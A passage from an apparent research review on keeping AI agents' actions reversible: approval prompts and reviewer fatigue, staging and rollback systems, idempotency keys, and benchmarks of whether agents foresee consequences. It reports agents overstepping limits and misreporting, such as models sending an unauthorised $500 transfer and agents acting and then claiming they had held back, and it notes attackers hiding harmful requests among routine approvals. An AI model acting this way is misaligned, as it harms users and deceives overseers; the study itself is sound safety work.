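Chen and colleagues also tested whether the gates accounted for a user's preferences. They took a set of cases and added a note about the user to each one that changed the right answer. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm a routine edit that another user had approved in advance. The edit has the same effect for both users, so a description of the action alone could not separate the two cases. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the notes to 56.5% with them, while the trained model's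 fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%.

### The cost of asking

In the replay, the rule requiring approval before every write would have interrupted about 22% of the agent's calls in benign runs. People who face that many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate could still be right. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making auto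 mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Even so, 13.6% is a very poor catch rate for a safeguard that many gates depend on.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what this kind of fatigue does to a gate. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

*r*(ℓ) = max( 0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*) )

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but the share caught falls to half by the 50th request and to a fifth from the 65th onwards. On a set of 125 difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer was asked about every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was asked about only 64% of the actions. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

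Turan makes clear that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. A fresh reviewer in the simulation makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers missed five in six dangerous commands even at the start. If real users are like them, asking less often would help, but the content of the requests would also need to improve.

#### What the request shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on the files.

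*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the final call reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests, half of them harmful.

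| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

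Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last step, which only organised the facts better, may have helped, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Nearly a quarter of the harmful requests still got through. Better prompts also took twice as long to read as the shortest one, so a user who faces hundreds of them may well stop reading.

Stating the consequence requires a program that tracks which data went into which file, because a description of each call by itself would not be enough. When Hossain and colleagues used that program as an automatic gate, it cut one agent's harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing users whether they can undo an action. Hossain and colleagues' prompts didn't include this information, so its effect on approvals is still unknown.

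#### Asking less often

A sandbox confines an agent to files and commands where mistakes do limited damage, which removes the need for most approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three requests instead of 720.

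Agents can also time their requests better. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to pause a long task to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. Pausing at these points took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred it. But the calculation assumes that the user can correct a mistake and carry on, so the user has to check an irreversible action before it runs, regardless of the calculated schedule.

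### How often agents take irreversible actions

The number of requests that a gate needs depends on how common irreversible actions are. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, although Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

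At that rate, a gate that asked only before irreversible calls would interrupt an agent about once in 125 calls. This is far less often than in the replay, but a small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, the chance of at least one in a task of 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

In reality they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share of tasks is likely to be lower.

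The 0.8% is uncertain because Claude judged each call from its context, which may not have shown whether a backup existed or the call was part of a test. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and long coding sessions count for more because they contain more calls. Waghmare and Sufi label 21.5% of the tools in their registry irreversible. The two figures are compatible, since agents may call a few harmless tools most of the time, but they rest on different definitions.

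As users of Claude Code gain experience, they check fewer actions in advance. New users use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. Monitoring is a reasonable way to supervise file edits, but it offers little protection against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

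*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that act on the outside world, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support work of medium consequence, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions also grew quickly. Downloads don't show how often agents call a tool or whether anyone could undo the result, so we can't infer from this trend how much the 0.8% has changed since Anthropic measured it.

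## Staging, transactions and rollback

Staging changes when an action happens, while a gate decides whether it should happen. A program prepares the effect and can still discard it before the commit, which is when the effect first becomes durable or visible to others. An email waiting for release is as easy to undo as a draft, so the agent can continue its task before anyone has decided whether to send it.

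Suppose a customer asks the travel agency to correct an address, book seat 14C and send a confirmation. Without staging, the agent changes the record, books the seat and sends the email one after another, and a mistake in the address may be found only after all three are done. With staging, a program changes the address in a shadow copy, which only this task can see, and puts the booking and the email in an outbox, a list of actions waiting for release. When the agent finishes, the program checks all three together. If they pass, it updates the real record and releases the booking and the email. Otherwise, it discards everything.

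Nobody else can see a shadow copy, so discarding it can't erase a colleague's later work. A conflict can instead arise at the commit, if a colleague has edited the real record in the meantime.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction and checks it as a whole, because each call can look harmless by itself. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for its colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may contain the key.

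Cordon runs between the agent and its tools, and handles a task in three phases. In the prepare phase, it applies changes to local files in a shadow copy, which the agent's later reads also use, and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each action drew on, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs. In the validate phase, it checks the staged changes, the outbox and these links as a whole. It then commits or aborts. The commit condition is

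commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the transaction, *E* its external effects, and *W* and *D* its local writes and deletions. *C*ₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. Cordon may commit only if the task passes validation, every external effect is still in the outbox, and it can still undo every local change. The time matters because a customer may withdraw approval after the agent has staged a booking, and the task should then fail validation.

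When it commits, Cordon can move a set of local files into place as one step, but it can't do the same for external effects, such as bookings with an airline and a hotel. If it releases the hotel booking and the airline then turns out to have sold the seat, someone has to cancel the hotel, as in a saga. Each outbox entry has a status and an idempotency key, so that after a crash Cordon can tell which actions it has already released. If it can't tell whether an action went through, it leaves a record for someone to review instead of sending the action again.

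#### What the tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which led an unprotected agent to commit a harmful effect. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the commit.

The researchers designed the workflows, adapted the competing defences and wrote the rules that define a violation. Cordon enforces those same rules, so its perfect score mainly shows that it applies them correctly. The figure of 14 is also hard to interpret. The workflows combine nine types of defence with five types of risk, so the figure appears to add up the results of nine different defences on five workflows each. A company that used several of these defences together might stop more.

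Cordon let agents complete ordinary tasks, so it did not stop 45 out of 45 simply by refusing every commit. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, agents succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on a set of command-line tasks they always succeeded with or without it. On the risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every approval request was granted, with about one request per workflow. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the requests were refused, because the runs ended sooner.

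Chen and colleagues also timed rollback in 15 trials that involved no language model. A script made a bad change to some files, undid it and checked whether work could continue. The table compares Cordon with commands from Git.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median time for the whole trial | Median differences left behind | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
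| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking, and adding the clean command didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast because it only has to discard staged changes, but the whole trial took longer than with Git because Cordon does more work in advance. The 4.17 milliseconds doesn't include the time needed to recover from a booking or an email that has left the outbox.

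Cordon can protect only against actions it can intercept. By default, it blocks network access for the commands an agent runs, so it would probably have stopped a raw web request like the one used in the PocketOS deletion, unless Railway was on its list of allowed hosts.

### When a later step needs a staged result

The airline creates a booking number when it receives the booking. While `book(14C)` is still in the outbox, the agent has no number and so can't add a suitcase to the booking. *Cordon* doesn't specify what the agent receives in place of the airline's reply, so the developer has to choose.

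| What the developer can do | When it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a placeholder and insert the real number at release | Later calls only pass the number on | The agent needs to read something in the reply, such as a new departure time |
| Give the agent a predicted reply | The tool is simple and predictable | Later steps rely on a wrong prediction and fail at release |
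| Commit the booking early, then continue | The agent needs the real reply | A mistake found later costs 60 to cancel |
| Hold the seat for real and stage only the purchase | The service offers a free hold | The hold lapses before the task is finished |

A hold is the best of these options where it exists, because it gives the agent a real identifier and the agent can cancel it for free. It also reserves the seat. A booking waiting in an outbox reserves nothing, and staging can lengthen the time between checking and acting, so the program should check the price and the seat again at release.

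The order of release also matters. If the program sends the confirmation email before it makes the booking and the airline refuses, the customer has a confirmation for a booking that doesn't exist. It is safer to start with the actions that can fail and end with those that nobody can undo.

### Acting first and undoing later

Staging doesn't suit every task. An engineer can learn whether restarting a faulty server helps only by restarting the real one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repairs cloud services by changing the live system and undoing the changes if they make things worse.

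STRATUS measures how bad a state *s* is by its severity:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ · |*A*| + *w*₂ · |*V*| + *w*₃ · |*L*|

*A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of violated service guarantees and *L* the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. Before a repair, the agent records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the agent commits the changes. Otherwise, a separate agent undoes the commands.

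In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the agent commits. In another, installing a bad update raises it from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state, returning the severity to 15. Because each repair either commits at the same or lower severity or is undone, the severity between repairs can never exceed its initial value.

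This proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make that more likely, STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time and refuses any action that has no undo. It replaces some destructive actions with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also keeps a stack of the changes and the earlier states, and undoes the most recent change first. The paper acknowledges that perfect undo remains difficult when an application has its own internal state or interacts with outside services.

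The guarantee has two other limits. It covers only the states between repairs. The commands run on the live system, so customers experience the severity of 30 while it lasts. Severity also omits some kinds of harm. Deleting a company's backups might not trigger any alert until someone needed them, so the comparison of severities would allow it. The rule that every action must have an undo protects against that kind of loss.

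In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of cloud repair problems. The researchers credit much of its success on complex problems to undoing a failed repair and trying another. Newer, stronger models may need fewer attempts.

Allowing only one agent to write is a severe restriction for a business that runs many. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task a transaction identifier and passing it to every system the task touches. A program could then find and revert that task's changes without undoing another agent's. The paper notes that researchers have studied coordinated rollback for databases and cloud applications, but not for the mixture of files, databases and web services that one agent may use.

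### How far back to go

Restarting a whole task discards good work, but undoing too little leaves a mistake in place. Zhai and colleagues studied how much to undo when users change their request while the agent is working. Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, goes through the agent's compensable and irreversible actions in order and asks a language model whether each one fits the new request. It rolls back to just before the first one that doesn't, undoing or compensating for actions from that point on where possible, and then replans the rest of the task.

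Suppose the agent searches for flights, drafts an itinerary, and books a flight for Tuesday and a hotel room from Tuesday. The customer then asks to travel on Wednesday. The Revision Absorber keeps the search results and the draft, cancels the flight and the room, and continues from there.

Zhai and colleagues prove that rolling back to this point costs the least, assuming that going further back never costs less and that only compensable or irreversible actions can conflict with a new request. The second assumption fails in this example because the draft still gives Tuesday as the date. The proof also compares only plans that undo everything after some point. If the customer had wanted a different seat on the same flight, the algorithm would also cancel the hotel, even though the room was still right.

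The published algorithm also undoes actions in the wrong order, starting with the earliest, whereas a saga starts with the latest. Suppose an agent changed a customer's language from English to French and then to German. The algorithm would restore English and then French, leaving the customer with French instead of the original English.

#### The results

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event or a trip. They ran each method 144 times, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. Wasted steps are actions that the agent took before the change and then discarded.

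| Response to the new request | Quality | Wasted steps | Undo and compensation calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knew it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77.1k |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136.8k |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116.6k |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137.0k |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110.0k |

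The difference in quality between the Revision Absorber and a full restart is small enough to be due to chance. The Absorber made far fewer undo and compensation calls, which saves money if each cancellation has a fee. But it used 17% more tokens than a restart, so preserving earlier steps didn't reduce the cost of running the model.

The test design partly explains the low number of wasted steps. The new request always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the agent normally had only one step to discard. In a separate simulation without a real language model, the Absorber wasted 2.10 steps when the request arrived very late, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

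With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48 and ignoring the new request 2.08. Rolling back to the right place was therefore no better than ignoring the request, presumably because the model planned the remaining steps badly. In the DeepSeek results, a breakdown by the share of reversible tools gives the "carry on" method scores of 3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92, which can't average to the 2.78 in the main results. The Absorber beats "carry on" at only one of the four levels in that breakdown.

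#### The cost principle

Zhai and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a new request conflicts with a compensable action, the agent can't avoid some loss, and if it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the request.

The proof follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so no experiment could have refuted it. But part of it doesn't quite follow, because the irreversible class includes actions whose compensation is prohibitively expensive, and for those, satisfying the new request is possible but expensive.

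Their numerical bound is a stronger claim, and their own case study contradicts it. As explained earlier, the bound of at least (1 − ρ)*n* hard-to-undo actions in a run of *n* assumes that the agent calls its tools about equally often. In the case study, the share of read-only or reversible tools, ρ, was 0.25 and the user changed the request after nine steps, so the bound gives

(1 − 0.25) × 9 = 6.75

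Only one of the nine steps was hard to undo. Agents tend to search and draft before they book and send, so a task can stay easy to undo for a long time even if most of its tools take actions that are hard to reverse.

The principle is more useful as advice to developers. A better planner can't recall a sent email, but a developer can change the tool so that it holds each email in an outbox first. Until the email is released, the action is reversible, and the user can change the request without losing anything.

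### Recording which steps depend on which

The Revision Absorber cancels the hotel unnecessarily because it has the order of the steps but not the dependencies between them. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents and records these dependencies. It pairs each step with a compensating step and stores three kinds of information outside the language models: the task's data, such as bookings; a log of each operation, with its inputs, outputs and reasoning; and a graph of the dependencies.

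SagaLLM's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. If a flight booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the hotel and train bookings that depend on it, then replans only the affected part of the trip. A seat change would not affect the hotel booking, provided the graph correctly showed no dependency between them.

Chang and Geng's evidence is qualitative: they gave four language models scheduling puzzles and described the errors. In one puzzle, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. they learned that an accident had tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which Pat left for the airport at 1:05, although in the original schedule Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's log of past operations is meant to prevent models from rescheduling completed actions like this.

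Chang and Geng compare SagaLLM with ordinary models using verbal ratings, such as "Always" for SagaLLM and "Rarely" for ordinary models, and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they describe the schedule from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. The puzzles require plans but no actual bookings, so they don't test whether the compensating steps work.

### When the agent's memory and the world disagree

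DeepSeek R1's mistake affected only a timetable. The same kind of mistake with a payment costs money, and it can happen even if the language model reasons perfectly. Many agent programs save checkpoints of the agent's memory so that they can resume after a crash. Suppose the travel agency's program does this:

1. It saves a checkpoint in which the customer has approved the ticket but the agent hasn't paid for it.
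2. The agent pays 400, and the airline accepts the payment.
3. The program crashes before it saves another checkpoint.
4. It restarts from the first checkpoint, and the agent pays another 400.

Restoring the checkpoint returned the agent's memory to an earlier point but left the payment in place. Recording the payment before making it wouldn't solve the problem, because a crash between the two steps would leave the agent with a record of a payment it never made. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that an attacker can also cause a repeated payment.

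Users can make the same mistake as the program if they assume that a rollback button restores everything. Yang and colleagues built an interface that previews which steps a rollback would restore and flags effects that it can't compensate for automatically. The 37 participants in their study felt more in control of recovery with this interface than with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded runs, so the study measured how people felt, not how often they recovered successfully.

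Rollback of any kind is uncommon in research on agents with persistent memory. *Always-On Agents*, the survey of 435 works, calls it "the rarest capability". The works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many deployed agents can undo their actions.

#### Idempotency keys after a restart

An idempotency key prevents the second payment if the program saves the key in the checkpoint before the agent pays, then sends the same key again after the restart. This works only if the airline supports such keys and stores them until the retry.

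*Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a program using one key for two separate purchases gets a visible error on the second. That is usually less harmful than creating a new key for each attempt, which can let a double payment through unnoticed.

A conventional program that reruns the same code can easily produce the same key, but a language model may write different code each time. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies what happens when an agent's block of code fails partway through. For example, a block might add an item to a basket, create an address and then fail to place the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent often rewrites the whole block and runs it again.

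A study of recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, found that in 30 of 143 cases where some changes had taken effect before the failure, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the estimated rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Twenty of the 30 recoveries duplicated something, four deleted the user's data, and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from one shopping app, and few involved models from 2026.

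In a small trial on 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had the model gpt-oss-20b supply an identifier for each operation, and a program returned the stored result if the model reused an identifier. Recovery was harmful in six cases without this system, five with it, and seven when the program also rejected calls that bypassed the system. These differences are too small to mean much. The system failed because the model often gave a new identifier to an operation it had already performed.

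Computing the key from the content of the call would avoid relying on the model. Such a key would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. However, in 30 cases across the sample, it would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, an agent that empties a basket may have to add the same product again, and a program that treated the second addition as a repeat would block it.

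A lasting order number is therefore a safer key than either, but no key can stop the agent from deleting the wrong thing or ordering the wrong product the first time.

Recovery is hard for agents in general. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of runs when no fault was introduced, but when the benchmark introduced a fault into runs they had completed, they recovered in only 46.7%. Trofimov and Novikov suggest holding back all the changes in a block of code until the block succeeds, though they didn't test this. A failure partway through would then leave nothing to repeat or clean up, but any line that needed a real booking number would still need a way to get one.

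## Whether agents take consequences into account

Agents recover badly from their mistakes, so it matters whether they foresee consequences before they act. A language model may have learned from its training text that deleting a folder destroys its contents, and so may not need a description of that effect. It may also act without using information available to it, as agents often did in the study of planning claims. Three experiments from 2026 help distinguish cases where agents lack information from cases where they have it but don't use it.

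### Tasks that an agent should not finish

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the data. The agent should complete one task, but the changed detail makes it wrong to go ahead with the other, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the company's registry gives 2025.

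An agent solves a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that guesses at random can't score more than 25%. The table shows three of the 17 models, each of which attempted every task once.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Solved the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
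| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, and GPT-4o had the worst at 33.0%. Models did best when the tools couldn't do what the user wanted (67% of pairs) and worst when two sources disagreed (28%).

About half the tasks asked the agent to change something, and the rest asked only for a report. Models refused or asked a question in 63.0% of the runs where making a change would have been wrong, and in 62.0% of the runs where giving a report would have been wrong. If they took consequences into account, we would expect the first figure to be clearly higher, because those mistakes would alter the world. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't treat a change to the world as a reason for extra caution. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two halves contain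 different tasks, and the reasons to stop may be easier to notice in one half than in the other.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained, it acted and then told the user it had held back. Of these runs, 98 were on tasks that asked for a change. The rate on those tasks was about 4% overall, but 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. These cases are worse than an open mistake because the user has no reason to check. In other runs, the agent noticed the problem too late. One user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked under contradictory conditions, and seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

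Some agents noticed the problem in time and still went ahead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a $500 transfer was missing, then sent the money without authorisation. In tasks where the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working, 74% of failures came after a tool result had shown that reason. A better tool description would have given those agents little new information.

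### What a lookup reveals

An agent can also fail because its tools leave out a fact it needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations have that name. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied what the search tool returned in this case and 15 similar ones. The cancellation tool's description always warned that the action was permanent. The table shows how often agents acted on a reservation, over 80 runs per agent for each version of the search. The first column shows the average for 36 earlier models (35 for the note).

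| What the search returns | Earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only reservation that exists | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, with this limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
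| Both | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the user is equally likely to mean either reservation, an earlier model that sees only the first will cancel the wrong one in about 40% of requests.

The newest models are much better at responding to a sign that something is missing. When the search returned a count of two, they opened the second reservation in every run and never cancelled either. Most earlier models could report the count correctly when asked, but didn't open the second record before acting. Agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they opened it, compared with 73.9% of the rest. Each agent chose whether to look, so part of this difference may reflect its general caution. More reasoning also helped. When gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95%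 to 3%.

No amount of reasoning helps if the search gives no sign of the second record. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user when one reservation exists, and α₂ the same probability when two exist. If everything the agent may read looks the same in both cases, then

α₁ = α₂

for every possible agent, because its choices can depend only on what it has read. The same argument applies to an extra instruction or a gate that reads only the agent's transcript. It can make the agent act less often, but by the same amount in both cases. With a visible count, an instruction to ask when several records fit cut the earlier models' rate from 54% to 9%. Even then, 16 of the 36 models mostly stopped acting when there was only one reservation, and only seven became cautious in the right cases alone.

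#### What the user claims

Users also make claims about consequences. In a second set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows an item count of 1. The item's existence belongs on the action's delete list, since the item will disappear with the folder. Among 27 earlier models that reliably deleted the folder when the claim was true, the average model deleted it in 28% of runs when the count contradicted the claim. When the user made no claim, the same models deleted it in 67% of runs, although the count was just as visible. Deleting is more defensible in that case, because the user said nothing false. The results were almost the same when the record listed the item instead of giving a count.

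A false claim about the reservations had the opposite effect. When the user added that there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva, the 18 models that reliably acted on a single match acted despite a count of two 78% of the time, up from 65%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier models check what users say about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking. The three newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

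#### Telling the user afterwards

If an action is reversible, an agent can reasonably act first, provided it mentions its doubt while the user can still undo the result. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 earlier models by adding a restore tool and stating that the action could be undone. Models that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two matches, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs, so users often weren't told what might need reversing.

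Some models mentioned the problem when it was too late to help. When the cancellation was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B acted in about half of the runs with a count, and its final message mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs where it acted.

#### Two customers with the same name

The retail tasks in τ-bench include a lookup that returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. No two customers in the original data share both, so the benchmark can't reveal that the lookup could return the wrong customer. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 earlier models. In the results below, the simulated user could give a street address if asked. Where the order of the two customers in the database could matter, the figures are averages over both orders.

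| What the lookup returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only customer with that name | – | – | 66.0% |
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street address partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the user gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

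When the wrong customer came first in the database, agents changed the wrong account in 25.8% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, tested on 40 of the tasks, did so in about a fifth of conversations. Masking the addresses prevented most wrong changes, but agents then read the options to the user and named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

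A formal check on preconditions could also miss this mistake. For example, an agent could look up the wrong customer by name and zip code and then cancel that customer's order. Agent-C's rule for cancelling an order could allow this because the order does belong to the customer the agent found. The street check works because it tests the missing fact on the server, but it assumes an honest user, so a company would still need proper authentication.

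Zhao and colleagues also had a Gemini model label 418 lookup tools. Among the tools in MCP servers and agent toolkits, 40% of those that limit their results did not indicate that more records existed. Nearly all of these return at least ten records, so they would show both Sophia Silvas but could omit an eleventh match.

### When reading closes an option

In these experiments, looking further could only help the agent. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether models notice when looking does harm. Opening a message can send a read receipt, for example, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. Zhang used a time-travel game to make the harm explicit. The agent may read some records, then travel back once and make one change, or two in a few worlds. Whatever it has read must stay true, so reading about an event can prevent the agent from changing it.

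In one world, a dance succeeds only if someone loads a dragon head onto a van and the agent sends the dancers to the right gate. The head gets left behind seven times in ten, but the agent can go back and load it. A notice gives the right gate, and a photo shows whether the head was left behind. An agent that reads only the notice can always succeed. If it also looks at the photo, it has a 70% chance of seeing the head on its stand, which it then can't change, so its chance of success falls to

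0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

In 30 of the 60 such worlds, one record is a trap like the photo. In 15, the agent must read a certain record to do well, and in the other 15, a record is worth reading even though doing so locks something. The last two groups distinguish an agent that understands the rule from one that just reads less. Each model played each world 12 times under each condition it was tested in. The table covers the 30 trap worlds, where the best strategy succeeds 91% of the time under the locking rule.

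| Model | Read the trap when it was harmless | Read the trap when it locked a fact | The same, with notes naming what each record locks | Success under the locking rule, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 45% |

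Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule but applied it too late. After a trap locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it in 39% of cases, nearly always writing that the attempt would fail. No other plan could have succeeded in those cases either. In one world, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed about 60% of the time and that reading a photo could make the task impossible. It read the photo anyway, which cut its chance of success to 30%.

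#### One reminder or many

The notes in the table remind the agent that reading has consequences and identify the fact each record locks. To find out which part mattered, Zhang tried a general reminder that "reading a record can make some changes impossible". When the reminder appeared once, in the rule just below the list of records, it removed about a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. When it appeared under every record, including harmless ones, trap reads fell to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, which is as good as the detailed notes, within the margin of error. The three models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of episodes.

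So these models could work out the consequence themselves but needed a reminder when they chose what to read. The experiment doesn't show whether repeating the reminder or placing it beside each option made the difference. Zhang also didn't test the repeated version in the worlds where a record is worth reading despite what it locks, and it might discourage agents from reading it there. The worlds are small and artificial, and a language model drafted and checked them. No version helped GPT-4o-mini.

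### Where a description should appear

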